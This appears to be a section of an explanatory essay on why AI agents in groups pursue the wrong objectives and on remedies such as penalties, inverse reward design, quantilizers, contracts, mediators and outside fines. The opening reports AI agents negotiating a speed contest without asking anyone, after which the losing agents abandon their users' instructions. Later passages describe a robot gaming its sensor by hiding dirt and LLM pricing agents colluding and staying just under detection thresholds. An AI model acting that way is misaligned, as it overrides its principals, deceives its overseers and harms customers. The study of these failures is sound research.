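Some Mythos 5 agents agreed, without asking anyone, to a contest in which the fastest version of the program would win. The agent working in Rust privately expected this test to favour Rust, and took care not to seem to be choosing a measure that suited it. The Rust version won, and the Go and TypeScript agents stopped following their users' instructions and handed over the codebase.

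The speed contest ended the fighting and gave identical agents a way to decide which of them should yield. But the agents had also replaced their users' objectives with one they negotiated themselves, and in that respect they had stopped working for their users. A user might have asked for Go because everyone on the team knows it, which the speed contest would not have measured.

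## What can a designer do, and how well does it work?

Anyone who had seen all three users' instructions could have prevented the fight over the codebase by choosing one language in advance. Designers rarely see all the instructions, but they can try to add what is missing from the objective, make agents pursue the objective less literally or less thoroughly, or change the game the agents play.

### Penalising known exploits

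The obvious repair for an incomplete objective is to penalise the behaviour it failed to rule out. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this on a simulated robot in a room of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot could vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, one piece at a time, or hide it under a rug. It earned a reward for every cell where a sensor detected no dirt, so hiding dirt earned the same reward as removing it. The true objective counted only dirt that reached the bin.

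A robot trained on the sensor's reward alone scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor. It covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt on board. The robot trained with this penalty also scored 23, but it delivered two pieces and covered none.

In this room, the penalty measures the gap between the two objectives exactly. Any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still inside the robot, so

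**rise in sensor score = pieces delivered + pieces covered or still carried.**

The second robot's sensor score rose by 3, but it made only 2 deliveries. It covered nothing, so it must have picked up one piece and never delivered it, although the paper says it did not do this either. A hard limit of one such lapse per episode would guarantee that deliveries fell at most one short of the rise in the sensor score, but Osei did not test such a limit.

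The penalty may not have been enough by itself. The second robot also trained for longer and learned from 20 demonstrations of proper cleaning, which supplied half of each batch of training data. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's results fell back towards their old level. The final test used the same floor plan on which both robots had trained.

The equation holds because Osei built the room and knew every way to fool the sensor. If a second robot cleaned the other half and either robot could push dirt across the boundary, each could raise its own score and lower the other's without penalty. Osei would then have to add that exploit to the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies again after every repair, because the agent can still use up whatever the list omits.

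*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a very capable agent could safely maximise a fixed objective only if the objective contained an astronomical amount of information about what people want. An objective with far less information can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited.

### Treating the objective as evidence

An agent can also treat its stated reward as a clue to what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The probability that a designer writes down a particular reward is then proportional to

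**exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training),**

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the stated reward to the true rewards that could have led the designer to choose it. If two possible true rewards fit the behaviour in training equally well, the stated reward gives no reason to prefer either.

In their experiments, the designer had considered only maps of grass and dirt, and rewarded a robot for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot then had to cross maps that were 5% lava. Suppose a short route crosses lava and is worth 8 points under the stated reward, while a detour is worth 5. The robot thinks the designer might value crossing the lava at −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability:

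| | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short route** | −2 | 8 | 18 | 8 | −2 |
| **Detour** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Even an uncertain robot crosses the lava if it maximises the average, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

Their robot reliably avoided lava when it could identify each type of terrain. It had much more trouble when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted terrain into grass, dirt and targets. The robot assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of its raw sensor readings, and no such sum exactly reproduced the classifier's labels. A robot this cautious would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method can also fail if the robot never considers a reward close to the true one.

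A pricing program that infers its owner's wishes protects customers only if the owner wants to protect them. If the program was tested only against competitive rivals, it would have little evidence about whether its owner approves of collusion, so it might ask before joining in. If the owner would welcome the extra profit, correctly inferring the owner's wishes would lead the program to join a cartel.

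### Optimising less hard

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard an agent optimises. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes her "quantilizer", which starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks those actions by the stated objective and picks one at random from the top few percent.

A quantilizer that uses the top 10% makes no action more than 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The expected harm from anything the objective left out is therefore at most 10 times what it is under the base distribution. If one in a million actions from the base distribution is disastrous, this quantilizer chooses a disastrous one at most once in 100,000 times, while a maximiser might choose one every time.

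The guarantee weakens over many moves. If the agent quantilizes each move separately, a particular sequence of three moves can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. These factors multiply in the same way when several agents act at once. If customers suffer only when two sellers both choose a high price, two independent quantilizers can make that combination 100 times as likely as in ordinary trading.

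*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization in three games by training agents to imitate only the human demonstrations that scored best on the stated objective. In one game, the designer wanted a simulated robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over.

The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games, but imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of them, a driving game and pinball. Pinball was the only game where quantilizers had a theoretical guarantee of minimum performance. The third was a hopping game, where a quantilizer using the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat imitation.

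### Restraint under competition

Training can also make an agent more restrained, as it apparently did for the more honest Claude Opus 4.8, but restrained agents may lose market share to others. If restrained and unrestrained agents start with equal shares of a market, and the restrained group shrinks by 5% relative to the other each period, it will have about 7% of the market after 50 periods, even if no designer changes any agent.

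*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about prompting or training individual models to cooperate. This approach depends on users and developers choosing to do it, even though a model can earn more by defecting in a one-round dilemma.

An agent can show restraint without earning much less, as GPT-6 Astra did in the vending machine game. Where honest agents earn as much as dishonest ones, designers have no competitive reason to abandon honesty.

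### Binding agreements

A contract can remove the reward for defecting. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), learning agents can propose payments to each other that depend on what each of them does. A contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it, and the payments are then made automatically.

One example uses the prisoner's dilemma from the LOLA experiment, where a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Under the contract, anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5:

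| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Row defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, as it would be with any fine above 1. Both players accept the contract, because refusing would lead to mutual defection and −2 each.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward if a single agent proposes the contract, everyone can observe the state of the game and all actions, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. At least as measured by total reward, this satisfies full implementation, which requires every equilibrium to be good.

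The agent that proposes the contract can keep the whole gain. In the example, it could charge the other player 1 point for signing. The other player would then get −1 − 1 = −2, the same as without a contract, while the proposer would get 0. Letting several agents make proposals can bring back inefficient equilibria.

The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total at every group size, while agents that learned separately ended up defecting. In Cleanup, agents earned points by eating apples, which grew only if someone cleaned a nearby river. Contracts let them pay each other for cleaning.

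Standard training often failed to find good contracts in the more complicated games. Training the agents under random contracts first, then letting them propose contracts, worked better. The possible terms, such as a payment for each piece of waste removed, were written by hand, which required knowing in advance which behaviour mattered.

Tewolde and colleagues tested similar arrangements on six language models in four social dilemmas. Without an arrangement, the models always defected in single-round games. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. A mediator is a third party that can act on players' behalf, following a published plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. This makes delegating safe, and a player who stays out while the other delegates gains nothing.

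Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when the models' partners changed. In simulations where higher-earning models became more common, contracts, mediators and the other arrangements produced more cooperation. In dilemmas without such arrangements, this selection favours defection.

But the theorem about contracts covers only the rewards of the agents in the game, so the same tool can enforce a cartel. In the four-seller market described earlier, each seller earns 0.20 per round at the monopoly price of 2.05. A seller that cuts its price alone can earn at most about 0.35. If a contract makes any seller that charges less than 2.05 pay the others 0.16, a seller gains nothing by cutting its price alone. The sellers then don't need to be patient or threaten a price war. A court would normally refuse to enforce this contract, but software that makes the payments automatically might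 not need one.

### Rules and fines from outside

An outside authority can fine sellers for colluding instead of for competing. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition for this to work:

**p × S ≥ Δπ,**

where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion per round, *p* is the chance that the evidence triggers a sanction, and *S* is the cost of the sanction to the firm. If collusion brings in an extra $100 and the chance of a sanction is 1/4, the sanction must cost at least $400.

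One study tested fines in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms run by language models each made two products, so they could collude by specialising, with each leaving one product to its rival. Some firms had no rules, some had instructions that banned collusion, and some were subject to a "governance graph".

The governance graph is a public set of rules for moving a firm between states such as active, warned, fined and suspended. One program checks the market for suspicious patterns, and another applies the penalties. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 100%, and firms that stop colluding can return to good standing. Each condition had 90 runs:

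| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the average collusion score in all six combinations of models tested. The written ban lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini.

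The threat of fines did not stop the firms from trying to collude. The system issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. The collusion score also measures specialisation and market concentration, two of the patterns that trigger penalties, so firms that learned to stay just below the thresholds would get a better score even if they kept prices high in some other way. Profits were 16% lower than with no rules, but part of that difference was fines, so it does not show how much buyers gained.

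Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested three measures on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller pricing game used by Fish and colleagues. These results come from seven runs per measure, using the instruction that had produced the higher prices in the original study. In the last column, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Measure | Average price | Position on the scale |
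|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The damages increased with how much and how long a seller overcharged. Garra did not tell the models about the deductions, and their notes showed no clear sign that they had detected them. The models' information showed only that high prices earned less. A real regulator would need a good estimate of the competitive price to calculate such damages.

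The third seller set prices around the old competitive level of 1.47. Its presence lowered the competitive price for the other two to about 1.38, and they charged less than that. Adding a seller is drastic, since someone has to supply the goods, and prices below the competitive level may not be a good target.

Seven runs of one model are not enough to rank these measures. The warning had a larger effect here than the written ban had in the Cournot market, but the models, markets and wording all differed.

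### Matching the remedy to the outcome

A remedy for one kind of bad outcome may not help with another, or may make it worse. For example, LOLA helps agents escape mutual defection without a contract, but sellers that learned to cooperate this way could harm their customers. The table includes the multi-task payments that subtract blind agreement between graders.

| Remedy | Players who hurt themselves | Outsiders who pay | Scores with nothing behind them |
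|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller objective or penalties | Works if one designer sets every agent's payoff | Works if the designer wants to protect outsiders | Works for known exploits |
| Inverse reward design | Little help if the payoffs are already right | Helps only if the designer would object | Encourages caution in unfamiliar situations |
| Quantilizers | Help if ordinary behaviour is cooperative | Weaker when harm depends on several agents | Help if ordinary behaviour is honest |
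| Contracts and mediators | Worked well in tests | Can enforce a cartel | No help if agents already get full marks |
| Outside fines | Can make defection unprofitable | Reduced signs of collusion in small tests | Need a way to detect empty work |
| Multi-task payments | Not designed for this | Not designed for this | Remove the profit from blind agreement, but not the equilibrium |

### Testing agents in groups

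Testing agents one at a time does not show which equilibrium a group will reach, and a single test of a group shows only one outcome. In Lee's markets with four Gemini sellers, 4 of 20 runs got stuck at a price far above the monopoly level. If the true chance is one in five, a tester who ran that market five times would miss this outcome about a third of the time. For an outcome with a one-in-ten chance, a tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers can also vary the opening prices and history, which can reveal equilibria that runs from the usual starting point never reach.

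The choice of training partners also affects what an agent learns. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained a small language model to set prices against different rivals. Against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed markup that kept its price close to the competitive level. Against a tit-for-tat program, it learned to keep its price high. Against a program that kept undercutting, it learned to match price cuts.

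Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. The model trained against tit for tat and the one trained against the undercutter could both earn nearly monopoly profits, so the researchers could not distinguish them by profits alone. To see how a seller would react to a price cut by its rival, they copied a market mid-run, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round, and compared the other seller's behaviour in the two versions.

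The model trained against tit for tat did not react to a price cut, so cutting would have been profitable. In the highlighted example, the model trained against the undercutter matched the cut in full, which made cutting unprofitable, but this happened in only four of nine training runs. Of nine language-model pricing agents that worked from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts.

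The choice of remedy depends on how rivals respond to price cuts. One seller that tries undercutting may be enough to break up the high prices if nobody punishes it, but if rivals match every cut, a regulator may have to make the high price itself unprofitable.

Testers cannot try every group. Tewolde and colleagues tested every match-up of their six models, but if a model can appear more than once, six models form 21 pairs, 126 groups of four and 3,003 groups of ten. Testers therefore have to pick combinations that are likely to cause trouble, such as a group of cooperative agents with one that always undercuts. Thresholds like the one in Manheim's model are a reason to test full-size groups too.
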